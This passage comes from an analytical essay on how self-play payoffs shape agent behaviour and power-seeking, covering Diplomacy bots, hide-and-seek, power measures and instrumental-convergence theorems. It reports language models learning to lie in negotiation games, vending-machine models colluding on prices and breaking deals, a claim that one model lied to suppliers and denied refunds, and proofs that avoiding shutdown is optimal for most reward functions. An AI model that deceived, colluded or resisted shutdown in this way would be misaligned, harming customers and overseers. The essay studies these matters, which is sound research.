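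Game theorists' standard way to narrow the choice is to rule out threats that the responder would lose money by carrying out. A responder offered $1 does better to accept than to refuse, so only offers of $0 or $1 remain. But agents that learn by trial and error needn't end up there, and people often refuse low offers. If a responder only ever sees offers of $5, a minimum of $2 earns it exactly as much as a minimum of $5, so training doesn't keep its minimum fixed. If dividers then experiment with low offers, a responder that refuses them loses money and learns to accept. The outcome depends on how much each side experiments and how fast it learns.

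*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes simulations that support this. Agents that learned from their own rewards reached fairer splits than agents that copied their more successful neighbours. Among the agents that learned from their own rewards, those that gave more weight to past experience and to future rewards generally reached even fairer splits. A designer who sets the learning rate for technical reasons may therefore also be choosing how generous the agent will be.

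Equilibrium selection is the problem of choosing among several equilibria. The choice is harmless if the copies will only deal with one another and any of the equilibria would suit their owner. For example, a fleet of identical warehouse robots can all pass on the left or all pass on the right. The choice can cause problems when the agent meets outsiders, or when the designer cares which equilibrium it reaches.

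### Diplomacy without talking

The clearest evidence from a large game comes from Diplomacy, in which seven players compete to control a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them together, and one player's army can support another's attack. In the no-press version, players can't talk and can signal only through their moves. Their scores add up to 100%, so the game is still zero-sum. But two players can gain together at the expense of a third, and the minimax theorem doesn't guarantee anything about how such alliances will form.

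Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA by self-play, without data from human games. They first tried a two-player version, France against Austria. DORA scored 87% over 26 games against top human players and was much better than any person they could find. But a program trained specifically to exploit DORA won 90.5% of games against it, so DORA hadn't reached a true minimax strategy.

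They then trained DORA on the full game and had one agent play against six copies of another. An agent as good as its opponents should score a seventh of the total, or 14.3%. One of the opponents, SearchBot, was an earlier program that had learned from human games.

| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
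| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

DORA beat SearchBot by a wide margin when it played alongside five copies of itself, but did worse than average when it was the only copy in the game. The lower half of the table gives a more informative comparison, between two runs that had the same payoff rule and training method and differed only in the random numbers they started from. Each agent still did badly among copies of the other.

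Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to how players coordinate. A supported attack works only if the two players' orders match exactly, so allies need a shared habit about who attacks and who supports. Either habit works if everyone shares it, but an agent whose habit differs from the other players' will keep supporting attacks that nobody makes. The researchers couldn't confirm that either run had reached an equilibrium, because their method isn't guaranteed to find one with seven players. Whatever the explanation, the payoff rule didn't determine which habits DORA learned.

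Self-play can work in some games with more than two players. The same researchers point out that it has produced excellent play in six-player poker, where players have little opportunity to cooperate. Dota 2 has ten players, but it is close to a two-player game because teammates who share all their information can count as one player.

### Why human data came back

Bakhtin and colleagues also trained agents that first imitated human games and then improved by self-play. When self-play could change every part of the agents, they drifted away from human play, so the researchers had to restrict the training to keep the benefit of starting from human games. In one agent, they stopped training early and never updated the part, learned from human games, that suggested moves during self-play. That agent scored 36.3% against six SearchBots.

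Their next system kept the tie to human play throughout training. As Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describe it, the program Diplodocus plans its moves to maximise

u − α · D(π ‖ τ).

Here u is the expected score, τ is a model that imitates human players, and D measures how far the agent's move probabilities π depart from that model's. The weight α sets how strongly the objective penalizes that departure. For a single decision, the best π gives each move a probability proportional to τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/α), where Q(a) is the move's expected score.

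Suppose people choose a familiar move 90% of the time and an unfamiliar one 10% of the time, but the agent expects the unfamiliar move to score two percentage points more. These numbers are invented, but the values of α come from the range the researchers used.

| α | Probability of the familiar move |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88% |
| 0.01 | 55% |
| 0.001 | Almost 0 |

With a high α the agent plays much like a person, and with a low α it plays mainly to raise its score. When planning, Diplodocus used several values of α to model players who varied in how human-like they were, then chose its own moves with a low α. It therefore expected the other players to follow human conventions but did not have to copy human mistakes itself.

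The researchers ran a tournament of 200 games, each with one program and six people. Each program played 50 games.

| Program | Training | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play tied to human play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a looser tie | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best reply to imitated humans | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play alone | 13% | 32 |

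The margins of error were three or four percentage points, so the tournament doesn't show that Diplodocus was better than BRBot or the best human players. DORA clearly did worse than either version of Diplodocus. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that more computing power wouldn't have fixed this, because a game of cooperation may have endless possible conventions and people use only a few of them. Their clearest example is that agents inventing their own language would almost certainly not invent English.

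### Language models start from human habits

Today's language models can use English, and they were trained on a great deal of text about bargaining, promises and fairness. One might therefore hope that they start close to a human equilibrium and that self-play will keep them there.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested this in three mixed-motive games. One was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or defect. A player scores more by defecting in any single round, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In another, Trust-and-Split, two players exchange messages and then claim coins. Each round the coins are worth 10 apiece to one player and 1 to the other, and each player sees only its own half of the information needed to tell who values them more. The pair does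 best if both are honest and the player who values the coins more takes them all.

With ordinary self-play, models from several families became greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, they started out fairly cooperative but stopped cooperating. In Trust-and-Split, they reported their private information honestly but still claimed all the coins. When the researchers kept the payoff the same and changed only the partner, to a frozen copy of OpenAI's larger GPT-OSS-120B, the model being trained learned to lie, for instance by insisting that scissors beat rock.

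Repeated games like these also have cooperative equilibria, since players can punish a defector in later rounds, but ordinary self-play kept settling on greedy play. However, Liao and colleagues found that their negotiating models scored higher with human partners after self-play, "despite a lack of theoretical guarantees".

Piche and colleagues tried two ways to make the models cooperate. One was to reward each player with the sum of both scores, which is λ = 1. The other, Advantage Alignment, leaves the payoff alone and changes how training assigns credit. At step t an action receives

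A_t + βγ · (Σ γ^(t−k) A_k) · B_t,

where A_t is how much better the action turned out for the agent than expected, B_t is the same for the other player, and the sum runs over earlier steps k. The factor γ discounts steps that are further apart. If the agent has been doing well, the sum is positive and training reinforces actions that help the other player. If it has been doing badly, training reinforces actions that hurt the other player. The number β sets how strongly.

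| Training in Trust-and-Split | Score with a copy | Score against a greedy agent | Greedy agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 27.5 | – | – |
| Summed rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Models trained on summed rewards cooperated almost perfectly with each other, but anyone else could easily exploit them. Those trained with Advantage Alignment earned a somewhat lower joint score but were better protected against exploitation. The method isn't fully reliable. Two of eight runs still ended in greedy play, and training collapsed with the same settings on a different family of models. Where the method works, the designer's preference for reciprocity is built into the learning rule, so someone who read only the payoff rule wouldn't see it.

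### Varied partners

Another fix is to train against more varied partners, in the hope that an agent that has met every kind of player will be prepared to play with people. The partners have to differ in the right ways, though. Piche and colleagues found that ordinary training with older copies of the model added as opponents produced greedy agents in every run. This may be because the older copies of an agent that is turning greedy are not very different from it.

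Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, had more success with strangers. Their agents, much smaller than a language model, played the prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds at a time. Half of the games were against another learning agent. The other half were against a fixed strategy, which the researchers drew at random by choosing five probabilities: one for cooperating in the first round, and one for cooperating after each of the four possible results of the previous round. The agents didn't know which kind of opponent they had. They learned to cooperate with one another, for the following reasons:

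1. An agent that meets many unknown strategies learns to work out its opponent's strategy during the game and adapt to it.
2. An opponent can take advantage of an agent that adapts, by behaving so that the agent's best reply is to cooperate on unfair terms. Weis and colleagues call this extortion.
3. When two learning agents both try this, each pushes the other towards cooperating, and training reinforces the result.

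Without the fixed strategies, the agents ended up defecting against each other. They also defected when they had the fixed strategies but could see at the start whom they were playing, so adding that one piece of information turned cooperation into defection with no change to the payoff. A designer would be unlikely to predict this from the rules of the game.

These repairs work well enough to suggest that self-play can be useful outside two-player zero-sum games. Specifying them is also far less work than describing good Diplomacy play by hand. Weis and colleagues had to specify a proportion, a way of drawing random strategies and what the agents could see. The designers of Diplodocus supplied a collection of human games and a few values of α, with a separate set for the first turn so that its openings would be as varied as people's.

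But each choice helps decide which behaviour the agent learns, and the self-play score can't show whether the choice was right. DORA scored very well in self-play. Bakhtin and colleagues discovered the problem by testing DORA against agents that had learned from people, and confirmed it by recruiting 62 people to play.

Training an agent to stay close to human behaviour also requires deciding which humans it should resemble. This was easy in Diplomacy, because players share a set of conventions and records of their games exist. In the ultimatum game, an agent trained to stay close to records of professional buyers would favour a different split from one trained to stay close to records of friends sharing a bill. A company training a negotiating assistant would have to choose between such records, and the choice could matter as much as λ, the weight on staying close to them.

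## What game would reward open-ended gains in power

Designers have trouble writing a payoff even for a negotiating assistant, which has a fairly narrow job, and power is a much broader aim. Rivals who keep improving make power useful, but training reinforces a gain in power only if the gain raises the payoff. In most games, further gains stop raising the payoff at some point, and that point depends on what the payoff measures.

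### Measuring power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measure power by how well an agent could do, on average, if someone handed it a goal at random. A goal here is a reward function R, which gives each state a number. The power of a state s is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)].

V*_R(s, γ) is the total reward an agent could collect from s by pursuing R perfectly. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E averages over a chosen collection of goals. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

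Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state has power 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can also move to a second state and stay there has power 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. An agent with n such states to choose from has power n/(n + 1), so the second option adds 0.17 and the tenth adds 0.009. On this definition, power cannot exceed 1, and an agent with many options gains very little from another one.

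The result also depends on which goals go into the average. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only goal is to be in the shutdown state, that state has the most power.

Empowerment, an older measure, leaves goals out. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce it by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open, because they like to be prepared. Empowerment measures this by how much an agent's actions can affect what it later senses. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) gives the one-step version:

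𝔈(s) = max I(A; S′ | s).

I is the mutual information between the action A and what the agent senses next, S′. It measures how many bits an observer who saw only the result would learn about the action. Empowerment is the maximum of I over all ways of choosing actions. This makes it a channel capacity, which engineers use to measure how much information a telephone line can carry. In a world without chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about, so eight results give 3 bits and sixteen give 4. An agent with no influence over anything it can sense has an empowerment of 0, which Salge and colleagues treat as equivalent to death.

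Maximising empowerment can lead to behaviour that most people would recognise as gathering power. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that it led agents to build a house in Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft, and associates the objective with collecting resources and staying alive.

However, empowerment can reward control over trivia. Ten light switches allow 1,024 patterns, or 10 bits, while a choice between two exits from a burning building counts as only 1 bit. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove that this can happen on any scale. An assistant told to maximise a person's empowerment can choose an interface with endless useless settings over one that lets the person reach every goal they might have.

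A designer who wants to exclude the light switches has to do so explicitly. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes a "sensor" that selects which parts of the future state count. The designer also has to choose how many steps to look ahead, and Turner and colleagues give an example in which the answer keeps changing as that number alternates between odd and even.

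Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with a measure closer to Turner's, which Heitzig developed with a colleague. For each goal g, let C(g) be the probability that the agent would reach g if it tried, with a discount for delay. Its power is then

log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over the possible goals and the exponent ζ sets how much reliability matters. Compare an agent that could reach any of three goals with probability 0.6 with one that is certain to reach a single goal and can reach no others. With ζ = 2 the sums are 1.08 and 1, so the first agent has more power. With ζ = 3 they are 0.65 and 1, so the second does. In simulations of random environments, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found that the measures they compared were correlated but agreed on the best state only about as often as a coin flip.

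Economists and military planners often use something simpler, a player's share of the resources. If player i holds x_i units, its share is

x_i / (x_1 + … + x_n).

A player's share rises whenever a rival loses something, even if the player gains nothing.

| Measure of power | What the designer has to choose | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average attainable value | Which goals to average over, and how much the future counts | The reward of the best state, averaged over goals |
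| Empowerment | What the agent senses, and how far ahead | Set by the number of possible action sequences |
| Share of resources | Which resources to count | 1 |

### Power among several players

Turner and colleagues define power for one agent in a fixed world. With several players, how well an agent could do depends on what the others do, and a game may have many equilibria. In 2021 Jacob Stavrianos, working with Turner, got round this by holding everyone's strategy fixed and asking how much each player could get by changing only its own. If σ stands for the players' strategies and σ_−i for those of everyone except player i, then

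POWER_i(σ) = E[max u_i(a_i, σ_−i)],

where u_i is player i's expected payoff, the maximum runs over its actions a_i, and the average runs over the goals it might have.

In a game of rock-paper-scissors, a win scores +1 and a loss −1. If both players always play rock, both score 0, but either could win every round by switching to paper. Each therefore has power 1, for a total of 2. If both play each move a third of the time, neither can average more than 0 by changing strategy, so their total power is 0.

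Stavrianos proves that this holds generally. In any game whose payoffs add up to a constant, the players' powers add up to at least that constant, and to exactly that constant only at a Nash equilibrium. While players make mistakes, each can exploit the others' errors, so several can have the power to win at once. As they improve, that spare power disappears, and one player can gain power only if another loses it. Turner had at first expected the total to stay constant however badly people played, though one early reader found the result obvious, since better play by one side leaves less room for the other.

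This matters for the argument that having rivals makes it worth seeking power without limit. Self-play with a zero-sum payoff can keep producing stronger players, but as they get stronger, their combined power, measured in that payoff, gets closer to a fixed total. A chess program can become far better than any person, but the total payoff from a game stays the same.

### Hold, grow or raid

The same gain can be worth different amounts under different payoffs. Suppose a player holds 60 units of a resource and a rival holds 40. The player has one move left and can hold, grow or raid. Growing helps both sides, but helps the rival more. If the player raids, the player loses 5 units and the rival loses 10.

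| Move | Player | Rival | Majority wins | Share | Absolute count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 60 | 40 | Win | 0.60 | 60 |
| Grow | 66 | 54 | Win | 0.55 | 66 |
| Raid | 55 | 30 | Win | 0.65 | 55 |

If the payoff is a win for whoever has the majority, all three moves are equally good. A payoff equal to the player's share favours raiding, although raiding leaves the player with fewer units than either other move and destroys 15 units in total. A payoff equal to the player's own holdings favours growing, even though growing brings the rival closer.

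The weight λ from the negotiation experiment connects these cases. If the payoff is the player's units plus λ times the rival's, growing is best when λ is above about −0.43, raiding is best when it is below −0.5, and holding is best only in the narrow range between. A designer who wanted a somewhat competitive agent could get any of the three, depending on the exact value of λ, which would be hard to justify to two decimal places.

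The majority rule gives all three moves the same payoff here only because the player is sure to win. Suppose the rival can seize 10 units before the final count. Holding then leads to a 50–50 tie, growing to a 56–64 defeat, and raiding to a 45–40 win. If the rival can seize only 5 units, the player wins with any of the three moves and has no reason to prefer raiding. A win-or-lose payoff can therefore strongly reward power, particularly power over the rival, while the outcome is in doubt.

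A player rewarded for its share can keep gaining only until that share reaches 1. A player with 90% can gain at most another 10 percentage points. Once its rivals have nothing, a player scores the same with one unit as with a million, so a share payoff gives it no reason to build anything more.

An absolute count is the only one of these payoffs that could reward gains indefinitely, provided the world can hold ever more of what is counted. But it rewards only what the designer chose to count. If the designer counts grain, a player has reason to seek land, allies or knowledge only to the extent that they bring in grain.

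### Eighteen supply centres

Diplomacy is a real game that combines these payoffs. The map has 34 supply centres, each of which supports one army or fleet, and a player who controls 18 wins outright. Centres beyond the eighteenth add nothing, so the game rewards conquest only until a player holds just over half of them.

Many games end before anyone reaches 18, and then the result depends on the scoring system. Draw-size scoring splits the points equally among the survivors. Sum-of-squares scoring, which Bakhtin and colleagues used for DORA, gives player i

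c_i² / Σ c_j²,

where c_i is the number of centres it holds and the sum runs over all players. Here is the leader's score in three invented endings:

| Centres at the end | Draw-size | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 16 for the leader, 10 and 8 for the others | 33% | 61% |
| 17 each for two players, the third eliminated | 50% | 50% |
| 18 for the leader, 16 for the other | 100% | 100% |

If the leader helps the middle player destroy the weakest one, the game moves from the first ending to the second and the leader gains a centre. Under draw-size scoring, the leader's score rises from 33% to 50%. Under sum-of-squares scoring, it falls from 61% to 50% because the other survivor has grown so much.

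Sum-of-squares scoring also gives a leader a reason to keep its rivals evenly matched. A player with 16 centres scores 61% if two rivals have 9 each, but only 47% if one has 17 and the other has 1. Draw-size scoring gives the leader a reason to eliminate rivals instead, even though the map and the rules of combat are the same. Tournament organisers had to choose between these systems, and so did the people who trained programs to play.

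### Staying alive

Survival might seem to avoid the ceiling, since an agent could always live longer. Joseph Suarez and colleagues tested something close to this with Neural MMO, which OpenAI released in 2019. They rewarded agents for staying alive on a large map, where up to 128 of them had to find food and water and could fight one another.

The researchers found that agents trained in larger populations explored more of the map, because they spread out to avoid competition. Those agents also did better when agents from different populations shared a world. Having rivals therefore made some abilities useful that a lone agent would not have needed.

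But a survival payoff rewards food, land and weapons only if they help an agent survive. An agent with a safe supply of food and water gains nothing by doubling it. If its neighbours can take the supply, it benefits from a larger stock or weaker neighbours, as in the version of the raiding example where the rival could strike back. How much power an agent has reason to seek therefore depends on how dangerous the designers made the world. Spreading out also helped agents live longer, without giving them power over anyone.

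Neural MMO 2.0, released in 2023, lets users define a wide range of tasks and rewards, so they can reward agents for more than staying alive.

### Rival vending machines

In a business simulation, money is a more natural absolute count, because it is useful for so many things. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, runs a simulation in which language models manage competing vending machines. In a recent version, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran their machines on a busy San Francisco street for a simulated year and could email one another under pseudonyms. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), they began to coordinate their prices once they learned they would be competing. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

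Whether breaking such a deal pays depends on the payoff and on how long the game lasts. Suppose two machines share 100 customers a week, each item costs them $1, and both agree to charge $2. Each sells 50 items and makes $50 a week. Then one cuts its price to $1.80 and sells 80 items, making $64 while the other makes $20. After a week the other matches the price, and both make $40 a week from then on.

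| After three weeks | This machine | Its rival | This machine's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the deal | $150 | $150 | 50% |
| Break it in week one | $144 | $100 | 59% |

An owner who wants the most money should keep the deal, while one who wants the largest share, or to finish ahead, should break it. If the game ended after two weeks, breaking the deal would also bring in more money, $104 against $100. None of these payoffs includes the effect on customers, who would presumably prefer that the machines had never made the deal.

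The vending results don't show which of these calculations, if any, explains the price cut. Researchers could learn more by changing only the payoff in a reproducible test of how language models interact in competitive markets, such as the one in *Market-Bench* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026).

A bank balance also doesn't show whether the money was earned honestly. *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (Blockchain.News, 2026) reports a claim that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made in April 2026. He wrote that his company's GPT-5.5 had beaten Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs' contest with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 had lied to suppliers and denied customers refunds. Altman had an interest in the comparison, but if the account is right, the more honest model also made more money. Even so, a model that refuses a refund keeps the money in its balance,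 so a designer who objects to this has to count refunds separately.

These contests tested finished models from different companies, so they show what behavior is rewarded when models are scored by their balance, but not what models would learn from self-play with that payoff. They also show the limits of money as a measure of power. Real money can buy land, lawyers or political influence, but money in the simulation is useful mainly for running vending machines. A larger balance doesn't extend a model's reach unless the designers add something else to buy.

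### Walling in the seekers

The games so far reward a player for having something, but one variant of hide-and-seek rewarded hiders for keeping food from seekers. Baker and colleagues scattered 50 pellets of food over a central square whose sides were two-thirds as long as the arena's. Two seekers tried to collect the food while three hiders tried to protect it with seven long boxes. Each pellet a seeker collected gave the seekers +3 and the hiders −3.

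Each game lasted 200 steps. The seekers could not move for the first 100, which gave the hiders time to prepare. The hiders could not move for the last 60, so they had to rely on whatever they had built to protect the food. After the preparation phase, the hiders lost a point for getting too close to the outer wall, a penalty meant to keep them near the food.

After about 70 billion samples of training, the hiders learned to push the motionless seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and wall them in with boxes. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance, then fetched a box without blocking its teammates' way out. They used two boxes to make the trap more secure. The hiders never built the large fort around the food that the researchers had hoped for.

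This was a good strategy because the hiders' best possible score was zero, which they got if the seekers collected nothing. A fort around all the food or a trap around both seekers would achieve this equally well, but the fort would have to enclose a large part of the arena, while the trap needed only a corner and a couple of boxes. The seekers were also easy to move because they had to stand still for half the game, a rule meant to give the hiders time to build.

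How much power the hiders gained depends on how power is measured. They ended with no more food than they had at the start, so a count of their possessions would show no gain. But the seekers' empowerment fell sharply because they could no longer reach most of the arena. Measured by what each side could still achieve, almost all the power had moved to the hiders. The designers had wanted the hiders to gain control over the food, but the payoff rewarded control over the opponents just as much.

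The penalty near the wall made little difference. When the researchers removed it, the hiders learned the trap with half as much training, and one of them stayed inside with the seekers. Baker and colleagues took this as further evidence that self-play can produce complex behaviour under many different rules. It is equally good evidence that a simple, zero-sum rule with no loopholes in the score can still reward a kind of power its designers had not thought of.

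### Would any rich game teach it?

Designers may not need to choose payoffs so carefully if power is useful for almost any goal. An agent that wants to win, survive or sell goods needs resources, options and freedom from interference. If this holds for most goals, an agent in a sufficiently rich game would learn to seek power under nearly any payoff. Instrumental convergence is the idea that many different goals lead to the same intermediate aims, and Turner and colleagues proved theorems about a version of it.

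The core of their proof is a counting argument. Suppose one door leads to a single room, another leads to two rooms, and the three rooms have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. The agent must choose a door, cannot come back, and will stay in the room with the highest reward it can reach. There are six ways to assign the rewards, and in four of them the best room is behind the second door. For any three rewards, the single room beats both others in at most half of the arrangements.

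Turner and colleagues prove that the same holds in much larger worlds where the options that follow one choice include a copy of the options that follow the other. Keeping more options open is then best under most reward functions, where "most" means at least half of the ways of rearranging any given reward function. Shutdown usually leaves an agent with only one state, so avoiding it is best under most reward functions. In Pac-Man, for example, staying alive keeps thousands of possible endings within reach.

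The advantage can be much larger than a bare majority. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* used a small world with four places where an agent could stay forever, one of which was shutdown. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) shows that avoiding shutdown is best in at least three-quarters of the arrangements in that world, and suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

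These results give reason to expect that an agent with an unknown goal will often find power useful. They are much weaker evidence about a game whose payoff has already been chosen. The theorems count all rearrangements of a reward function equally, but as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, a designer doesn't pick one at random. In the hold, grow or raid example, the majority rule makes an extra unit worthless once victory is safe, no matter how many other payoffs would have made it valuable.

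The count also depends on how someone divides the world into states. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can wander through but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. If we object that a sensible agent would see all of Dreamland as much the same place, then we can no longer infer much about shutdown from the number of states either. The problem is practical as well as philosophical, because a game designer decides whether a castle is one state or fifty.

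Keeping options open can give an agent more power without being the best way to reach its goal. Turner and colleagues describe a choice between two junctions. One gives access to three final destinations, and the other leads more directly to two of those three. With random rewards, the first junction has power 3/4 and the second 2/3. But the first is the better choice only when the agent most wants the extra destination, which happens one time in three. Otherwise, the second is better because it is more direct.

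Thorstad also objects, more broadly, that the theorems don't establish how much power an agent would pursue, or whom it would harm to get it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't necessarily rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Whether an artificial agent has comparable scruples depends on its training. An agent rewarded only for its final balance has no reason to develop them, so Thorstad's point is most reassuring where designers have managed to reward something besides winning.

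Competition is a better reason than the theorems to expect power-seeking in games. If a rival can strike back, a player has reason to weaken it, even when the rules reward only winning. The seekers in the corner and the leader who raids before the final count are examples. But this reason applies only while the rival can still affect the result, and only to the kinds of power that help in that game. A Diplomacy player has reason to learn to capture supply centres, but not to look for influence outside the map.

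*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reaches a similarly mixed conclusion with a more general argument. It proves that power, under several definitions, is useful for a wide range of goals, but also that no such definition can rank every pair of options an agent might face. In many situations, then, knowing that power is useful doesn't help predict what an agent will do. The paper argues that such predictions are more reliable when an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Most published games either end before a player can gain that much power, as Diplomacy does at 18 centres, or limit that power to a small arena.

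The theorems also concern agents that pursue their reward function perfectly in a finite world that they can fully observe. Turner and colleagues caution that trained agents are rarely optimal and that their results don't prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. In a warning later added to Stavrianos's post on power among several players, Turner calls it a misconception to treat a reward function as specifying an agent's goal. He argues that reward strengthens whatever produced the rewarded behaviour, which need not be a desire for the reward or for what it measures. A game that rewards every additional unit of power could therefore produce an agent that is very good at collecting those units but doesn't seek power anywhere else.

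## Whether winning strategies carry over as intended

An agent can carry over skills from a game, such as planning ahead or spotting a bluff, and also aims, which it keeps pursuing after the game ends. A salesperson who practises poker might get better at reading customers without wanting to take their money, or might start to treat each sale as a hand to win. A test of how well the salesperson reads customers would not distinguish these two outcomes. Most self-play experiments measure skill, and there is much less evidence about aims.

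### What hide-and-seek taught besides hide-and-seek

Baker and colleagues trained their hide-and-seek agents further on each of five new tasks in the same simulated world, with the same kinds of object and the same possible actions. They compared these agents with agents that started from scratch and with agents that had first been trained with count-based exploration, which rewards visits to unfamiliar states.

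| Task | What the agent had to do | How hide-and-seek agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Lock and return | Find and lock a box among six rooms, then go back to the start | Slightly better than both others |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it had to discover | Slightly better than both others |
| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both others |
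| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear from view and say how many went each way | Slightly worse than count-based exploration |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as starting from scratch, but slower to learn |

The last row is surprising because building forts in hundreds of millions of games did not help these agents build a shelter around something else.

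Baker and colleagues think the agents' skills were "entangled", meaning that training could not easily separate fort building from the situation in which the agents had learned it. On this account, the agents reused their ways of perceiving and remembering the arena, which helped with some tasks, but could not reuse their building skill. Tests at different stages of training fit this explanation fairly well. Agents got better at the navigation tasks, which rely on memory, as hide-and-seek training progressed, but their performance in the building tasks was unrelated to that progress.

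Baker and colleagues ran most of these comparisons only three times, with a small neural network trained in only one kind of arena. They expected more varied environments to produce skills that transfer better. Language models are a natural place to test this, because their training covers a great variety of situations before self-play begins.

### From poker to mathematics

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple trading negotiation, then tested them on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The figures are average scores in per cent.

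| Model | Before training | After imitating expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

None of the games contained a mathematics problem, so this is real transfer. Training on Kuhn poker alone, which uses only three cards, raised the smallest Qwen model's score to 43.4. However, the three models that gained 8 to 10.5 points were base models, with little training beyond predicting text. The other two, which had already learned to follow instructions or reason through problems, gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. Self-play may therefore teach much of what other training would have taught.

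Training collapsed when the researchers replaced the improving opponent with one that moved at random. Against a fixed language model, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, the learner's win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning improved less than under self-play. Liu and colleagues conclude that the learner had found weaknesses in that opponent. In self-play, the learner won between 50.9% and 52.3% of games against a slightly earlier version of itself, so it always had a well-matched opponent.

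To find out how poker could help with mathematics, the researchers had GPT-4.1 look for three habits of reasoning in the models' games and mathematics solutions. Late in training, models worked through a problem case by case in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, as one would expect if they used the habit mainly where it applied. Finding the same habits in both places suggests that the models learned them from the games, but doesn't prove it.

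The transfer also depended on a technical choice. Like GameSmith's later method, SPIRAL subtracted the result expected from each seat before deciding which moves to reinforce. Without this correction, but with the same game and payoff, the models' written reasoning before each move gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and their benchmark scores fell.

Liu and colleagues also tested the smallest Qwen model on three games it had not practised, with Gemini-2.0-Flash as the opponent.

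| Unfamiliar game | Win rate before self-play | Win rate after self-play | Win rate of an instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snake | 7.8% | 31.6% | 25.2% |
| Pig Dice | 0.2% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Truth and Deception | 49.6% | 84.0% | 75.5% |

The final column shows how much of the improvement ordinary training can produce. A model that wins 0.2% of games of dice has probably not understood how to make a move, and learning to follow the rules accounts for most of its later success. The model also improved at Truth and Deception, a game in which one player tries to mislead another, but nobody tested whether it became more likely to deceive a person who had asked it for help.

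Ilya Sutskever praised self-play in 2017 for producing "something out of nothing", but by November 2025 he was more cautious. In an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that self-play as practised in the past, with agents competing against each other, was "too narrow". He thought it was good for negotiation, conflict, strategy and certain social skills, and said that related methods had found a use, such as debate between models or having one model look for mistakes in another's work.

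The SPIRAL results are evidence against a strict reading of Sutskever's view that self-play is too narrow, since training on poker improved performance in mathematics, and GameSmith's larger collection of games produced further gains. The results are compatible with the weaker claim that self-play adds little to models that already reason well. Even the few skills Sutskever lists are a reason for concern, because negotiation, conflict and strategy are much of what an agent would need to gain power over others.

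### Superhuman Go programs with a blind spot

Skill can fail to carry over to a new opponent, even within the same game. Self-play took Go programs far beyond human strength, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. A Go program with a true minimax strategy would not have this weakness.

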